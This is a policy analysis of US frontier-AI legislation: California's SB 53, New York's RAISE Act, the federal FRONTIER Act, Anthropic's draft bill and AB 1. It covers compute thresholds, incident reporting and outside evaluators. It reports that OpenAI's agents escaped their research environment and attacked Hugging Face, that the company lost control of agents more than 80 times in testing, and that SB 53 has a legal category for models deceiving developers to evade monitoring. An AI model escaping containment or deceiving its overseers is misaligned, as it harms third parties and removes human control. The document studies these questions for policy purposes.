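If a developer found that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 lets the developer release it if the developer's own framework allows that and the developer honestly publishes a summary of the results. SB 53 therefore burdens developers less when the threshold catches a harmless model, but it also does less to guard against a dangerous one.

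### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to remove the ban and rewrite the act along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

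New York's choice of a financial regulator may prove useful. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that states could securely exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. A state that sees reports from several other states is more likely to notice that a developer's account is incomplete.

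Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. According to KPMG (2026), it is based on the California and New York laws and adds further requirements. KPMG suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice if Congress doesn't pass one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. If so, what makes a framework good enough matters well beyond California, and the states' agreement that frameworks should be published doesn't answer that question.

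### The first year under SB 53

SB 53's first big test was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack lasting about two and a half days by hundreds of OpenAI's agents that should have stayed inside the company's research environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

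Yet Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law's definitions suggest why. A critical safety incident has to fall into one of four categories:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
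3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The agents attacked a company's computers, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. Only the fourth category seems like it might apply, and it would require evidence of both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

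SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly than SB 53. If a covered model acted without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. A swarm of agents breaking into another company would plausibly have met that definition, if the model was large and expensive enough for the bill to cover it. Wiener told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. The narrow definition has little to do with compute thresholds, since even a perfectly chosen threshold doesn't help if a developer can lose control of its agents without having to report it.

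OpenAI itself seemed to accept that SB 53 was too weak. In August, it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The next month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this might violate SB 53. The law handles this kind of breach best because a court would only need to decide what the company had promised and whether it had published the documents, not whether its safeguards were adequate.

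Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing its investigations.

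The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. These let a court order a company to change its conduct. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could perhaps use it to bring a claim based on a breach of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids, although an internal policy isn't necessarily part of a published framework.

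According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this account, but if it is even roughly right, the state learned about most of these incidents through its own investigation rather than the reporting channel that SB 53 created.

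*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 and similar laws, describes their approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say. But SB 53 gives the government few tools for those checks. It doesn't require audits, and it doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a company or test a model.

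Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The state could make frameworks more useful by requiring detail, but the present law doesn't let it require a particular level of safety.

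Newsom now wants to go beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, announced plans for mandatory safety standards and oversight. Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026) reports that the proposal includes baseline standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency shutdown authority for the state and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. SB 1047, which he vetoed, also included outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but it gave the developer control of the shutdown. Two other bills would also take California beyond disclosure. AB 1 would amend SB 53, and SB 27 would limit development above 10^25 operations.

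## The 2026 Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the law's threshold. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

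backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. It also reports a clarification on social media that the total includes reinforcement learning. That matters because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so the company can't have got below the line just by leaving that stage out.

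Some models have crossed the 10^26 threshold, but Anthropic, a leading company, has also been releasing frontier models that haven't. In 2025, the law firm Orrick warned of the opposite problem, that more and more models would cross the threshold and the law's scope might expand. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 was consistent with that warning.

### What a model below the line escapes

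SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic itself. According to the National Law Review's summary, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one model above 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes the run. Kaplan said only "most", so some models may have exceeded the threshold, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, did. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

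But a company covered by SB 53 can have models that the law doesn't cover. The requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports apply to "frontier models", and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't one, whoever built it. Suppose a company has an old model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases a new one, trained with 8 × 10^25, that is much better at hacking. The company has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from the old model, but it can release the new one without a transparency report. If it then lost control of the new model and somebody was injured, it wouldn't have to report that as a critical safety incident either.

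An equally efficient competitor that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. This gap is worse because the state wouldn't even have a framework covering the competitor's other models.

The California Legislature expected its law to miss some dangerous models, but it had in mind future ones from smaller companies or behind the frontier. The Claude models come from one of the largest AI companies, and some were at the frontier.

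The Department of Technology's yearly review could correct this, though slowly. The department must recommend definitions that apply "frontier model" to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to pass an amendment.

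The consequences elsewhere are smaller. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, so a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 is still presumed to have systemic risk. "Considerably less" than 10^26 might mean less than 10^25 for some models, but the Commission could still designate those as having systemic risk. Trump's order of June 2026 uses tests of hacking ability rather than training compute.

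The disclosure shows that 10^26 operations no longer separates frontier models from the rest. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A model below the legal threshold may also still have safeguards, since Anthropic had a safety framework before any law required one.

### Why less computation is enough

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Some of the gain comes from model design, some from better training procedures, and some from data. Cohere's 2024 brief cites research in which developers improved models without using more compute by removing duplicates and low-quality material from the training text. Small improvements can produce a large gain because they multiply. Ten improvements of 20 percent each raise efficiency by a factor of 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2, so a developer that made ten in a year would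 need about a sixth of the computation for the same result.

Reinforcement learning adds abilities that pre-training alone doesn't bring out. After learning to predict text, a model trains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. The acceleration began in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning.

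A comparison of two OpenAI models makes it less likely that this is a coincidence. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A compute threshold that counts both stages treats their operations as equal, although an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for further pre-training.

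These laws don't count the computation a model uses when it answers, which can also replace some of the computation used in training, as in Ansari's example. A legislature would struggle to include it because the amount depends on the customer, who can use the same weights to answer one question in a second or to run a team of agents for days.

Finally, a developer can use distillation, in which it trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose the larger model has a trillion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text, and then trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those:

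- writing the text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 operations
- training the smaller model: 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The total is 1.4 × 10^25 operations, about a twentieth of what the larger model took, although the smaller model benefits from much of what the larger one learned. The European Commission would count both steps but not the training of the larger model. A company that built both models is still covered because of the larger one, but a company that distils a competitor's model through the competitor's public service may have no covered model.

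### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, the amount it takes after t years is:

10^26 ÷ 6^t

That gives about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 years). A legislature that meets every year and takes another year to bring each law into force would always be behind.

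The 10^26 threshold comes from Biden's order of October 2023, a little over three years before Kaplan's post. At a steady sixfold gain per year, an ability that took 10^26 operations then would take roughly 4 × 10^23 now, which is one twenty-fifth of the AI Act's lower threshold.

This last figure is probably too low, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who apply the rate of progress measured at the frontier to much smaller runs will overstate what a small laboratory can do.

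Progress may have sped up. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of that, so efficiency may not be improving seven times faster. This possible acceleration is still a good reason not to write a fixed rate of decline into a statute.

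The drift also makes dangerous abilities cheaper. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. A year of sixfold progress would reduce the cost of an ability that needs that much computation to $12 million, and two years to $2 million, even if chips didn't get cheaper. A threshold lowered to keep covering a particular ability will therefore reach start-ups and eventually universities, because they will be able to build models with that ability.

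### What the critics got right

Critics of compute thresholds predicted much of this. Heim and Koessler were partly replying to Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research laboratory in 2024. The company's brief draws on her paper. It contrasts compute with other thresholds in safety policy. Doctors use low birth weight to identify infants who need more care because the relationship between weight and harm is direct and well documented. By contrast, researchers have found tasks on which models get worse as training compute increases.

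Some of the brief's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than compute. The brief lists small models that beat larger ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that outperformed Falcon 180B, but a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence for the critics because it concerns the training compute of frontier models.

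Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the problem would persist because AI companies already want to use less compute to save money, and a threshold gives them another reason. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Those rules discourage growth a little, but banks want to grow anyway.

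Ball then argues that legislators face a problem whether or not they raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If they raise it, the law covers only the largest companies, which he thinks already test their models seriously, while others soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they don't, the law will eventually cover much of the industry. In 2026, a fixed threshold seems to be failing because the number of models above it keeps growing while some of the best models stay below it.

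Compute thresholds do give small developers some protection, which is the usual defense of them. A company that can't afford $70 million of computation doesn't have to hire lawyers to find out whether SB 53 applies to it. But legislators didn't think the compute threshold protected small developers enough. In an earlier draft of SB 53, they added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. With a revenue test in place, the compute threshold does much less to protect startups, and protecting them can't justify a threshold that misses models from Anthropic.

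Heim and Koessler offer a stronger defence, arguing that a filter for scrutiny can tolerate a fairly high error rate. But this depends on having time to adjust the threshold, and California's law has been in force for less than a year.

### Better triggers

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Some 2026 bills propose 10^25, which would match the European Union's threshold and very likely cover most of the Claude models that California now misses. By the calculation above, that would make up for only about 15 months of progress. It would also cover many old or mediocre models, which is acceptable if their developers only have to publish a report, but much less acceptable if they have to wait for permission.

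A law could instead set its threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. That would keep the number of covered models manageable without constant amendments, but the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, and covering these Claude models requires a lower one. If the largest run reached 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26 and the same Claude models would fall below it. Companies would also need to know how much compute their competitors had used, which many keep secret.

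#### Company spending

A law could instead define the covered company first. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which suggests using a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has two spending tests, $100 million a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. At 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so for a company that pays for little besides computation, the second test is stricter than the European threshold.

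Anthropic would meet a spending test of this size however efficient its training became. The test also works better when the danger comes from inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the duties don't depend on a particular model qualifying. It also avoids much of the incentive problem Ball raises, since an AI company that wants to stay at the frontier can't easily stop spending money.

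A company-based rule can miss a small company that cheaply distils or fine-tunes a dangerous model. Lawmakers also have to decide which of a company's models the rule covers. If it covers all of them, the developer has to write risk reports even for low-risk models, such as a spelling checker. Lawmakers could instead cover any model that ranks among the company's most capable on the company's own tests, regardless of its training compute.

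SB 53 already has a company-size test, but that test applies only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold. If the law covered companies that met either test, Anthropic would stay covered even if it never trained another model above 10^26 operations. The legislature would still have to extend the law's duties to Anthropic's models below that threshold.

The state report that Newsom announced in November goes further by recommending baseline standards that, in the words of the California governor's press release, "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that removes the problem of models just below a compute threshold, but a start-up with two employees would need to meet the same standards as OpenAI unless the standards varied with risk.

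#### Capability indices

A regulator could also measure general ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that accounts for each one's difficulty. A threshold on such a score would apply to equally capable models regardless of how efficiently they were trained.

The score isn't available until there is a model to test, so a company couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply. A good general score is also weak evidence of a specific danger such as skill in virology. Regulators would need one index for everyone, because companies that could choose the index could also choose which tests to include. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's index with many private benchmarks, and a reference page titled *Epoch AI* notes that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

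California's 2025 expert report favoured a broader assessment. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's summary, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a small model that helps design malware would receive scrutiny, while a large one that a business uses only for analytics might not. But somebody has to examine the small model first to learn that it can help design malware, so a law still needs a simple way to decide which developers to ask for information.

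#### Pretraining loss

The newest candidate is pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text. Kaplan's post was a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

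Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects how well the training worked. If a company reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but a loss threshold will still cover it. For this reason, a METR commenter quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called loss "directionally much better than just compute".

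The trouble is that loss doesn't register anything that happens after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

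A rule that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than the pre-training it replaced. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the measure. A company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so have a misleadingly high loss. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other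 ways to slow development.

A law would also need a common test, because companies currently measure loss with their own code. Outsiders can compare how quickly each company's loss falls, but not the loss values themselves. A regulator could solve this by measuring loss itself on a secret collection of text, but it would need access to the model from before reinforcement learning, a version companies rarely release.

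Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That makes sense for companies deciding how fast to proceed, but it would be hard to apply as a statute's definition of who must comply, because a developer might not know until late in development which measures it had triggered. A legislature could more easily combine a spending test, which a company can check in its accounts, with a power to designate other models whose abilities prove alarming.

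### What a missed model costs

When a reporting law doesn't cover a model, the government loses information. For a Claude model below 10^26, California might not receive the intended uses, a summary of the risk assessment or its results. That loss matters, but the company may publish much of this voluntarily, and officials can ask for the rest. Even Ball, who wanted to stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models, thought reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute could give policymakers "some peace of mind".

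A missed safeguard is harder to make up for than a missed report, because officials can ask for the report months later, when it is too late to recover stolen weights. If California had required strong weight security only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the law would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable. Anthropic might have secured them just as well anyway, but a less careful company with an equally efficient model could have skipped strong security to save money.

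International limits on training have a similar problem. Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development described in the LessWrong discussion, relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner and a pause can't safely last as long. One commenter replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which may still be above 10^26 operations.

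Heavier duties also give companies more reason to stay below the threshold, and rising efficiency makes this easier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a company whose planned model needs 1.1 × 10^26 operations could get below 10^26 by waiting less than three weeks. For a model that needs 2 × 10^26, the wait would be under five months. Hardly any company would delay a frontier model by five months to avoid publishing a report, but if crossing the threshold meant waiting six months for a permit, the delay would save time.

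## Outside evaluators in three bills: the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and AB 1

SB 53 lets a large developer judge its own safeguards. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would use compute thresholds to bring in outside evaluators as well: the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives; a rival federal draft by Anthropic; and California's AB 1, which would amend SB 53. They differ mainly in who chooses the evaluators, what standard the evaluators apply, and who can stop a model if the evaluators find something alarming.

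### Three sizes of developer in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The duties grow with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

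| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

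The yearly audit checks only whether a large developer followed its framework. The assessment of a very large developer also covers whether the framework was good enough, which nobody has the power to decide under SB 53. A company with a vague framework could easily pass the audit and still fail the assessment.

A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a level. As under SB 53, some well-funded laboratories therefore escape the heavier duties. For example, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned $40 million doesn't even count as "large". This gap is odd because the bill also covers the risks of using models inside the company, and a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself may have little revenue.

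The FRONTIER Act would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The bill lists the topics these requirements must cover but leaves open how strict they can be. A rule that every framework must describe how the company protects its model weights would be a reporting duty. If the rule also required protection good enough to keep out foreign intelligence services, it would be a fixed safeguard. The Under Secretary could therefore require fixed safeguards without Congress voting on them.

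The Under Secretary can also change the compute threshold, but only by raising it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk and to take rising algorithmic efficiency into account. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, as the 2026 Claude models show, but only Congress could lower it.

### What the licensed evaluators see

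The bill calls its licensed evaluators "independent verification organizations". To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only if every element of the plan is adequate.

The developer then hires a licensed evaluator and must give it timely access to unredacted documents, staff, computer systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer may set security and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets, but the evaluator must describe any material limits on its access in its report.

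Evaluators must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means much the same as in SB 53, which is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

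This is a kind of risk threshold, but it rises with the model's usefulness. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model easily passes if the test simply compares averages. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, don't accept a higher risk of death because a plant sells more electricity. The benefits also go mostly to the company and its customers, while everyone bears the risk. Like any risk threshold for AI, the test depends on unreliable estimates, in this case of both the benefits and the harm.

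### From a bad report to an emergency order

A licensed evaluator has to write a report at least every six months, and the following steps come after it:

1. The evaluator sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the evaluator what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
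4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary of the main findings, including the evaluator's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The evaluator must report within seven days if it later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has gained new abilities. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

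The bill provides penalties of up to $1 million a day for a company that denies access, skips a report or misstates important facts, but it doesn't clearly penalise one that rejects the evaluator's advice. For example, if the evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and that the company's filter is too weak, the company might reply that it considers the filter good enough. The Under Secretary's rules must include "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. If they don't close it, the company still faces an embarrassing public report and perhaps a stronger case against it if somebody sues.

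The government can do much more if the catastrophic risk is imminent. An evaluator that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary can order the company to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect as soon as the department serves it on the company, and it normally covers fine-tuned versions of the model. It must state the criteria for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

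An emergency order can also let the company keep using the model if it adds specified safeguards, such as a better filter. The government then chooses the safeguards, but only for a model it has found dangerous.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue emergency orders only for models above the compute threshold, so a model below it is exempt from these orders as well as from reporting. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations turned out to be an imminent danger, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order for it, even though Anthropic would probably count as a very large developer.

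Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an evaluator after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, companies could wait until about the middle of 2028 to hire one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day Obernolte introduced it. A new Congress begins on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again if it doesn't pass before then.

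### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, low enough to cover many Claude models that the FRONTIER Act would miss. It also requires outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains, the evaluators would only have to register and could certify themselves without meeting any set standard.

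To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and also requires the danger to be imminent. But under Anthropic's draft a judge decides, and owes no deference to the department or the evaluators. The department has to build its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator has found.

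The judge also has to consider how an order to block the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had taken two of its models offline four months earlier. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That fear is reasonable, because an official who can shut down a product overnight could use that power to punish a company for its politics. But a bill could let an order take effect immediately and lapse unless a court approves it within, say, two weeks. That would give the company court review without leaving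 a dangerous model in use during the case.

The draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had asked for. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "regulatory authority with teeth" and said the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse of that power. Anthropic's framework for governments, published in June, already included external evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state AI rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

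Like the FRONTIER Act, the October draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

Critics also object that the draft can't adapt, because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With the state laws gone, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a law which overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. If an agency could set the standards, a future administration might loosen them, but a bill could protect against this by writing minimum standards into the statute and letting the agency add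 to them. Anthropic's draft has no such minimum for evaluators.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other problems. The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on company security and notes that it covers models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research.

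### Would evaluators compete to be lenient?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer that hires a strict evaluator pays its fee and also pays for any delays and repairs that result from its findings. If the law accepts any registered evaluator, the developer can save money by hiring a less thorough one. Some companies would still choose a respected evaluator to protect their reputation, but those companies probably need checking least.

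The FRONTIER Act makes leniency riskier for evaluators, because the Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The evaluator can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator that doubts a client's safeguards therefore has good reason to put its doubts in writing.

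How well this works depends on how many clients the evaluator has. Suppose it has n clients that each pay the same fee F, and one of them will leave unless it gets a favourable report. An honest evaluator keeps (n − 1) × F. If a dishonest report has a probability p of costing the evaluator its licence, it can expect to keep n × F × (1 − p). Dishonesty then pays if:

p < 1/n

With four clients, it pays only if the chance of losing the licence is below one in four. With one client, it pays unless the evaluator is certain to lose the licence, since an evaluator that loses its only client has no income left to protect. That is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, because few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, and some evaluators may depend on one of them. The calculation leaves out professional pride and the hope of future clients, but a legislature shouldn't rely on those.

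The chance of detection also matters, because inadequate safeguards may stay hidden until something goes wrong. The bill explicitly lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check earlier findings, which could raise that chance.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on evaluators. The bill protects licensed evaluators from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that their willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. There is a case for some protection, because few organisations would take the work if a single mistake could cost them billions. But someone hurt through an evaluator's carelessness could not sue it, so the threat of losing its licence would be its main reason to do the job well.

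A licence also doesn't change who picks the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they select. It proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had a similar problem with independence. Federal regulators formally recognised the main agencies, but the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

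Lawmakers will have to work this out soon. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and legislators are still learning about the pitfalls, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

### AB 1's embedded evaluators

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. Under the bill, the state assigns the evaluators, who are "embedded" at the company. Similarly, government examiners have long worked in the offices of large American banks for much of the year.

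A company that can't choose its evaluator can't pick a lenient one. An embedded evaluator is also more likely to notice a problem between formal reports. But evaluators who spend years in a company's office may start to see things as its staff do, so the state would be wise to rotate them.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the bill lowers SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The bill also replaces the revenue test with one based on spending. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary from Bauer-Kahan's office, describes a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Only large developers get embedded evaluators. A well-funded laboratory with no products would count as a large developer, although it escapes SB 53's framework duty and the FRONTIER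 Act's upper levels.

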